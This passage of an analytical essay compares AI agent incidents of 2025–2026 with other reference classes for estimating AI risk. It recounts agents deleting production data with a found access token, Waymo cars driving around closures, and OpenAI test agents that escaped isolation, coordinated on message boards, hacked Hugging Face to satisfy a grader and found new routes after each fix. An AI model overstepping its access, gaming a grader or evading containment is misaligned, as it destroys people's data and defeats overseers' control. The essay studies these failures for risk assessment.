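The second deletion is closer to the example of the storage agent. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* relays founder Jer Crane's account. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found, which nobody at PocketOS had realized could authorize the deletion. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups.

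The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers cannot operate without the software. PocketOS eventually got its data back. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot itself, and it isn't clear whether the agent looked for a token because it was denied access or used one that was at hand.

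Either way, a mistaken belief about what the volume contained would be enough to explain the deletion. The agent's resourcefulness made the mistake worse, because without the token it would presumably have had to stop and ask. The recent backups didn't help because they were on the same volume as the data. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to stop the agent.

### A slip with quotation marks

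Some agents make a mistake and stop. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on Cursor's user forum, describes an agent carrying out a fix that it had proposed and the user had approved. While removing a leftover folder, the agent put the quotation marks in a Windows command in the wrong place. As a result, the command applied to much more than that folder and deleted about 128 gigabytes, including most of the user's desktop. Nothing had blocked the agent, and it did not try anything else afterwards. It reported the mistake, apologized and told the user, who had backups, that it couldn't restore the files.

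This is almost an ordinary bug. The deletion did not serve the task, and it ended when the command finished. The agent had asked for permission first, but the user approved a description of the fix rather than the faulty command.

Another forum post, *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, describes the same mistake. The user asked the agent to delete some files it had downloaded. A program among them was still running, so Windows had locked its files and the deletion failed. The agent then tried a more forceful command but got the quotation marks wrong, so the command targeted the entire drive. Folders in use by running programs survived.

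Here an agent's persistence led it into a random-looking error. It tried to get past locked files to do what the user wanted, but the wider deletion was not chosen for its results. The error would not have happened if the agent had stopped at the locked files. The locks also protected part of the drive, because they worked regardless of which files the command named.

Two anonymous posts are weak evidence, but the repeated slip looks like a shared fault, so one such agent might not catch another's mistake.

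An agent can also stop when told and do serious damage later. Tom's Hardware reported that the developer Alexey Grigorev asked Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website on the same infrastructure as an existing one, although the agent had advised against sharing it. Grigorev forgot to supply a file that described the existing setup. Without it, the agent began creating duplicates, and Grigorev halted it midway. The agent stopped, but the order to stop didn't correct its false picture of the setup, and in later work it deleted the live setup, including a database with two and a half years of records.

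### Closed lanes and patrol cars

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo driverless taxis entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back freeway traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the taxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked the shoulder too.

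California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

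Waymo had tried to repair the problem after the first halt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the report, the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

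A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone has a mistaken belief, while one that recognizes it but gives more weight to avoiding something else has, in a small way, a mistaken objective. Waymo addressed both errors by improving recognition of construction zones, raising their priority over other hazards and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

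Cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. An incomplete fix would be enough to cause this, and nothing in the recall report or the news coverage suggests that the software adapted to get around its new rules. The events also clustered, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May, as expected of cars that run the same software.

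On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar fault, in which cars stopped for school buses but drove on before the buses had turned off their flashing lights. With both the hand signals and the school buses, the cars could respond to the order to stop but didn't obey it for long enough.

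NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. Such a car continues on its path, whereas the car on the shoulder changed its path to get past the police. Video shows the shoulder manoeuvre but not whether the car had recognized the patrol cars as an order to wait.

Waymo could still correct the cars itself. When it took freeways out of service, the cars stopped using them. The restriction presumably limited the routes the software could consider, rather than acting as an obstacle during a trip. This is a cruder method than building a car that can interpret police roadblocks, but it doesn't depend on the car recognizing one.

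### A test that agents would not give up on

The most determined attempts to get past barriers happened in a laboratory, not in a product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security tests in July 2026 in which agents had to find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and mostly from one another, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks.

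The agents were blocked partly because the test was hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up and that some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

The agents were wrong about both the objective and the facts. Many were trying to satisfy the program that graded the test, not to solve the exercise as intended. Most had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but some kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and days of intrusion gained them nothing. Telling the agents so might have ended much of the activity, though their objective would still have been wrong.

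The agents' response to repairs is the clearest contrast with an ordinary bug. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team began closing the route the agents had used and removing exposed credentials. The team later rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and had set up another board. Waymo's June repair failed because it didn't cover every case, whereas OpenAI's repair prompted the agents to look for another route.

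Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents shared what they found and one agent's success could help all the others. Such inconsistency would be a reason for hope in a single agent, where repeated attempts might outvote a bad one.

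The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Nobody seems to have ordered the agents to stop during the intrusion, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have obeyed. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, after its own monitoring raised an alarm.

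Accounts differ on who warned whom. OpenAI says it traced the intrusion to its own agents and notified Hugging Face. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also rejects talk of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. These are allegations, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that every major laboratory faces the same challenge. Poor oversight is compatible with an explanation based on agents that search for gaps, since poor oversight accounts for how the intrusion could continue for days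 and the searching accounts for why the agents kept finding new approaches to try.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that oversight would have made a large difference. Its public product's instructions and controls reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for the original tests.

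### The incidents compared

The table leaves out Grigorev's case, where the reporting says less about how the agent came to delete the data.

| Incident | Apparent task | What was in the way | Tried another way? | Stopped when told? | Reach of the harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Work on Lemkin's software | Empty query results and a freeze | No sign of it | No, it broke a standing order | One customer's database | The deletion finished, and Lemkin recovered the data |
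| PocketOS, April 2026 | Fix a credential mismatch | The mismatch | Yes, with a token it had found | Nobody had time to tell it | One company and its customers, for about 30 hours | The deletion finished, and the company got its data back |
| Cursor, user's desktop | Remove a leftover folder | Nothing | No | Nobody told it | One user's files | The command finished, and the user had backups |
| Cursor, D: drive | Delete downloaded files | Locked files | Yes, with a stronger command | Nobody told it | One drive, except folders in use | The command ran out of files it could delete |
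| Waymo, autumn 2026 | Drive passengers to a destination | Closed lanes and patrol cars | Yes, at least once | Unreliably on the road, but yes when the company withdrew freeway driving | Eleven entries into closed lanes, with no reported injuries | Police, the DMV and Waymo |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pass a security test | Isolation and very hard tasks | Yes, repeatedly | Nobody told them during the intrusion | Systems at several companies | Monitoring, and people who shut the agents down |

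Four of the six rows include an attempt to get around an obstacle, but these attempts required very different abilities. The stronger command, the spare token and the shoulder of the road were all readily available, so a weak pseudo-agent in Grace's sense, with a habit of trying the next thing, could have used any of them. Only OpenAI's agents had to create their own workarounds, and only they are known to have replaced one after somebody blocked it.

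The harm stayed far below the scale of a whole society in every case, which supports the locality argument's conclusion but gives less support to its reasons. Lemkin's rollback, the desktop user's backups, the police on the freeway and OpenAI's decision to end the tests would all have limited a deliberate attack too. The four deletions also stopped spreading because a deleted file doesn't delete other files, which has nothing to do with barriers. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, each discovery on the message board gave other agents new ways to make more discoveries.

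### Which incidents become public

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often agents push past obstacles. Suppose 10,000 agents get stuck and 4% try something unsafe, roughly the share Chen and colleagues measured in their laboratory test. If ten of those 400 agents destroy something valuable and their owners write about it, the news will include those ten but none of the 9,600 that stopped or merely wasted time. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells products to prevent such damage, and a count of failures means little without the number of tasks. Recall reports are less selective because the law requires companies to file them, though they too omit the closures at which cars behaved properly.

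Selective reporting is a smaller problem for judging the largest harm so far, because people would know if an agent had wiped out a national payment system. The absence of such a disaster is evidence about agents with the permissions they had in 2025 and 2026, usually with somebody watching. Lemkin was documenting his experiment in social media posts, and police were already on the freeway when the Waymo tried to pass them. An agent with control over many companies' data could repeat the PocketOS mistake in the same nine seconds on a much larger scale.

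When agents intrude on systems, even the largest harm may be uncertain, whereas a deleted database is obvious by the next morning. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents posting messages and getting online, but the leaders who handled the outage in July still did not know what it meant.

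## Which past events to compare AI errors with

The storage agent's owner might want to know how likely the agent is to misbehave on its next run. In the tests described earlier, the rate was 1.9% for a recent model doing office work, about 4% for agents stuck on a software repair, and 43.6% for agents urged to finish a task that required breaking a company rule. These tests counted different kinds of misbehaviour, but the storage agent's run could belong to all three groups, because it is office work, the agent may find a folder locked, and a company document may forbid getting around the lock.

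A reference class is the set of past cases from which people estimate how often a new kind of event will happen, or how bad it will be. One event belongs to many classes and can have a different probability in each. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that this difficulty affects other definitions of probability, such as degree of belief, as well as the one philosophers usually associate it with, frequency within a class. He proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. The probability that the agent does harm *given that it meets a lock* then has a definite value, and so does the probability given that it does office work, but the owner still has to decide which to act on.

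A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrow classes have few cases. The owner may have seen this agent encounter a lock a dozen times, whereas the record of software in general covers decades and billions of machines. The locality argument relies heavily on the size of that record, but hardly any of the programs in it searched for a way past a lock.

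### What a clean record can prove

Suppose each case has the same small probability p of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that N cases all pass without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If catastrophes occur at a rate of p per case, the chance of seeing none in N cases is 5% when pN is about 3. So if N cases have produced no catastrophe, people can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N.

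| Cases without a catastrophe | Rate is probably below | Catastrophes this leaves room for in the next billion cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the true rate could be zero. A million error-free tasks would still be weak reassurance about an agent that does a billion tasks a year.

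A record with no catastrophes can bound the catastrophe rate only for cases of the same kind. If none of the million coding-agent tasks that Google reviewed ended in catastrophe, the rate for such tasks is probably below three in a million. That record doesn't bound the rate for agents that run power grids, because it doesn't include any.

Copies of one model can also make a record look larger than it is. Suppose a million clean tasks came from 20 models that did 50,000 each, and a catastrophe depends on whether training gave a model some dangerous habit. If 50,000 tasks are enough to reveal the habit, the record contains only 20 independent cases. From these we can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of models built this way have the habit.

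### How a rare kind of error can supply most of the risk

It matters if a record mixes different kinds of error, because a rare kind can cause most of the catastrophes. Suppose 99% of AI errors behave like bugs, and one in a million of these ends in catastrophe. The other 1% behave like agents that look for a way past obstacles, and one in a thousand of these ends in catastrophe. A million errors would then include 990,000 bug-like ones, which would cause about one catastrophe, and 10,000 agent-like ones, which would cause about ten, or roughly nine tenths of the total.

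Anyone who examined a hundred of these errors would probably find at most one agent-like case and could reasonably conclude that AI errors are bugs. Even the first 100,000 errors might not correct this impression, because there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them would cause a catastrophe.

| Share of errors that are agent-like | Catastrophes per million errors | Share of the risk from agent-like errors |
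|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 1% | 11 | 91% |
| 10% | 101 | 99% |
| 50% | about 500 | 99.9% |

With these numbers, a record from years when most AI systems only answered questions would badly understate the risk once most of them act.

The result depends on how much more dangerous the agent-like errors are. If they were only twice as likely as bugs to end in catastrophe, the 1% would account for about 2% of the risk. To account for half, they would have to be 99 times as likely. A defender of the locality argument can therefore accept that some AI errors are agent-like but deny that they are anywhere near 99 times as dangerous as bugs.

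Repeated tries could make the ratio that high. In the earlier example of three barriers, which was also invented, 500 tries at each barrier made getting past all three roughly 770 times as likely, even though one failed try in ten raised an alarm. Nobody has measured the ratio for real systems, which have yet to produce a catastrophe of either kind.

### How published schemes classify the mistaken agent

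Published lists of AI risks disagree about how to classify an agent that is competent but mistaken, so they don't settle which errors belong together. The three power-grid agents from earlier can serve as test cases. The uninformed agent lacks the maintenance record. The compliant and resistant agents share a mistaken objective, but only the compliant one stops when told.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) would class all three failures as accidents. Its definition covers any case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. If the robot's objective is wrong, it may knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. If its objective is right but it has learned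 too little, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. These categories come close to separating mistaken objectives from mistaken beliefs.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the think tank CSET, also uses one broad class. It describes two imaginary blackouts at the same electricity company. In one, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the company's software responds to the apparent oversupply by shutting down several power plants. The brief calls this a failure of robustness. In the other, the software makes huge profits during a heat wave by running turbines past their physical limits, because it doesn't account for wear. This is a failure of specification, in which a system tries to achieve "something subtly different" from what people intended. The compliant agent makes almost exactly this error. The brief also includes failures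 of assurance, in which people can't adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. The resistant agent would probably also count as one of these.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes all such failures as "malfunctions", which it divides into reliability challenges and loss of control. Reliability challenges include invented legal citations and faulty code. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The compliant agent fits neither category well. The report discusses mistaken objectives under loss of control, but an operator can stop this agent with a single order. Even the resistant agent counts as loss of control only if cutting its power or removing its access would also fail.

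Shah and colleagues draw the sharpest distinction, calling harm a mistake only if the reason for it lies outside the system and its training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly separates accidents from cases in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. But Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are "not a categorization". The areas overlap, omit some cases and group risks by the remedies they need.

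| Scheme | Uninformed agent | Compliant agent | Resistant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Arnold and Toner | Accident (robustness) | Accident (specification) | Accident (specification and assurance) |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (neither part fits well) | Malfunction (loss of control, if nothing else stops it) |
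| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment |

Most of these classifications come from applying the definitions, and some are debatable. Even so, no scheme puts the compliant and the resistant agent in different main groups, although only the compliant one stops when ordered to. The schemes exist to organize research, policy and safety measures, and a group that is useful for those purposes can still include errors with very different chances of ending in catastrophe.

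In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects to "accident" on different grounds, arguing that the word absolves developers of responsibility for risks they should have taken seriously. He expects most of the existential risk to be "structural", meaning that, as with climate change, companies and individuals accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Nobody would intend the resulting disaster, but it would be foreseeable.

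Several readers replied that "accident" doesn't imply innocence. The presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame, and in aviation the word roughly means an unplanned and undesired loss. Krueger answered that he mainly objects to having only two categories, accident and misuse.

The dispute is partly about a word, but Krueger's point also changes which past events are relevant. If disasters come from organizations that cut corners, AI should be compared with industries under similar pressure, and the safety record of well-regulated airlines may be far too optimistic a guide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) looks for similar gaps in existing frameworks by matching three of the 2016 problems with real cases.

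### The case for a single class

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with unintended harm, and security specialists with deliberate harm. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, thinks they should work on both together. Leveson (2020) proposes a definition that combines safety and security, and stresses that neither is the same as reliability. The compliant grid agent, for example, is reliable but unsafe, because it consistently overloads the line.

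On this view, a loss happens when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits, whatever anyone intended. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of what it controls, and many losses occur because that model is wrong. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may shoot it down, and the loss is the same whether a broken radio or an enemy's trick misled the crew.

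Engineers who work this way start with the losses they can't accept and then look for commands that could cause them. A command can be harmful in itself, be missing, come at the wrong time or last too long. For the storage agent, they would start with the loss of a company's only copy of its customer records. They would first ask how a delete command could reach that copy, and then why anything would send one.

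This is a good argument for using the same methods against bugs, mistaken agents and attackers. It doesn't show that all three cause losses equally often, or that a barrier that has worked well against one will stop another. When engineers extend Leveson's method from safety to security, they still have to add deliberate actions to the possible causes. They would have to make a similar addition for an agent that searches for gaps without meaning harm.

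A second argument for a single class comes from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is a "separate species" and expect it to transform the economy over decades, spreading most slowly where errors are dangerous.

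This gives people time to find and correct errors. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect accidents to do most of their damage locally, which gives governments a reason to prevent them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries that used it. Competition did erode safety among steamboat operators and meatpackers, but regulation could make companies bear the costs.

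However, like Shah and colleagues, they separate accidents from misalignment, and they count an agent that escapes and copies itself as misaligned. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero, much as better measurements can show that an asteroid will miss the Earth. They exclude military AI. They also accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, which they see mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

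The incidents of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is the kind of check they describe, since a regulator withdrew permission after fairly minor failures. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mostly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents were still in testing. Nobody had trusted those agents with Hugging Face's servers, so extending trust gradually couldn't have limited their reach, and much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which wasn't running the test. The remedies in the essay hold up better than the comparison, because they include the kind of monitoring that OpenAI had left switched off.

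### The case for separate classes

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, argues that the comparison with ordinary engineering does not hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the best practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

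Such practices work, according to Byrnes, because engineers know exactly what a device has to do in every situation they care about, and which temperatures, loads and attacks it has to survive. They also understand the device well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They compare test measurements with those predictions, so they learn more than whether the device passed. His former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked in the sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could try it there first.

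Suppose somebody wants an AGI to found and run an innovative company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. Byrnes argues that the AGI would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of. Its makers could test it safely only in conditions very unlike those in which it would eventually operate.

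He compares this to the worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, wouldn't show whether the full-power bomb would ignite it. The small explosions belong to a different class, so they don't add to N in the 3/N bound, no matter how many there are.

Byrnes argues that it isn't enough to specify what a system must *not* do, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI won't break the law. That approach is close to Leveson's, which one of Byrnes's readers recommended. A capable system will find loopholes in literal rules, and if it has to follow their spirit instead, a long list is no easier to enforce than "don't do bad things".

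His answer is convincing for rules that the AI system itself has to interpret, but less so for external limits, such as a backup on a disconnected disk, at least until the system can persuade somebody to connect the disk.

Another reader suggested that if 99.9% of an AGI's copies behaved well, engineers could build a reliable system from unreliable parts, as they do with computers. That would require the bad copies to fail independently, which the evidence on shared errors makes doubtful.

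Byrnes considers the engineering standards the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation, including AGI, and says that nobody is close to meeting them. Researchers studied the reliability of agents in conventional software long before language models, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether that work applies to modern agents.

### Officials, insiders, epidemics and invasive species

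People who doubt that software is the right comparison have proposed or could propose several others. Each resembles a mistaken agent in some respects.

Honest but wrong officials pursue a bad plan competently and find ways around objections. Shah and colleagues' imaginary city planner, which hides complaints because it believes people would agree "if they knew better", is much like them. This class of events includes far larger disasters than software has caused. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, China's leaders set impossible production targets and punished critics, while local officials reported harvests that didn't exist. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. Many officials lied, so not all the errors were honest, but famine wasn't the plan's aim. A mistaken plan with enough power behind it can therefore harm a whole society without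 anyone intending that harm.

Officials work at human speed, though, and they need other people to carry out their plans. Those people can delay, leak or refuse, whereas an AI agent with enough permissions may not need anyone's help.

In its second line of defence, DeepMind treats an agent like a trusted insider, who has legitimate access and may know where the defences are weak. But how often employees betray their employers is a poor guide to how often agents will do harm. Shah and colleagues point out that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive, for instance through the threat of prison. That threat doesn't restrain the storage agent. Dishonest employees also tend to hide what happened, whereas the agent that deleted a user's desktop files reported its mistake at once.

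Epidemics resemble AI errors in that both spread through copying and contact. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can pass from one agent to another, and that agents built on the same model may fail together, though they found little evidence of this in deployed systems. A virus gets past a barrier only when a variant happens to succeed, while OpenAI's agents found new routes within days and shared them with one another. But agents can also be easier to contain than a virus, because a company can update or switch off every copy of a model on its own computers. It can't recall a model that it has released for anyone to download.

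Invasive species show how hard it can be to reverse a decision. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across much of the country, and nobody has managed to remove them. By an old rule of thumb in ecology, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies often found higher rates, but the pattern resembles the mixture of errors above, with a small minority causing most of the damage. Toads differ from goal-directed AI, however, because they don't plan and don't depend on computers that somebody can turn off.

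| Past events | Get around obstacles? | Act in many places at once? | Stop when told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | No | Yes, if many machines run the software | Usually, once people withdraw the software |
| Mistaken officials | Yes | Only through other people | Often, but some resist |
| Dishonest insiders | Yes | Rarely | Usually, once somebody catches them |
| Epidemics | Only through new variants | Yes | No |
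| Invasive species | To some extent | Yes, over years | No |
| AI agents in 2025 and 2026 | Often | Yes, if many copies run | Not reliably |

None of the older classes of events combines skilful search for ways to reach a goal with the speed and reach of software, so none can supply a failure rate for agents that have both. Bugs have struck millions of machines at once without any such search, while officials and insiders have searched skilfully but only in a few places at a time or with other people's help. These classes can still inform parts of an estimate. For example, past software updates show how many machines one company can reach in an hour, and thefts by employees show which kinds of access people abuse without anyone noticing.

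The closest reference class is recent AI agents, whose record is short but growing quickly. How long that record stays relevant depends on how fast the agents change. Shah and colleagues expect each generation of AI to resemble the last, because large sudden jumps have been rare in their own reference class, technologies that many people were working hard to improve. But they expect this continuity relative to the computing power and research effort that go into AI, rather than calendar time. If AI systems speed up AI research, a record only a year old could describe agents quite unlike the ones people are about to run.
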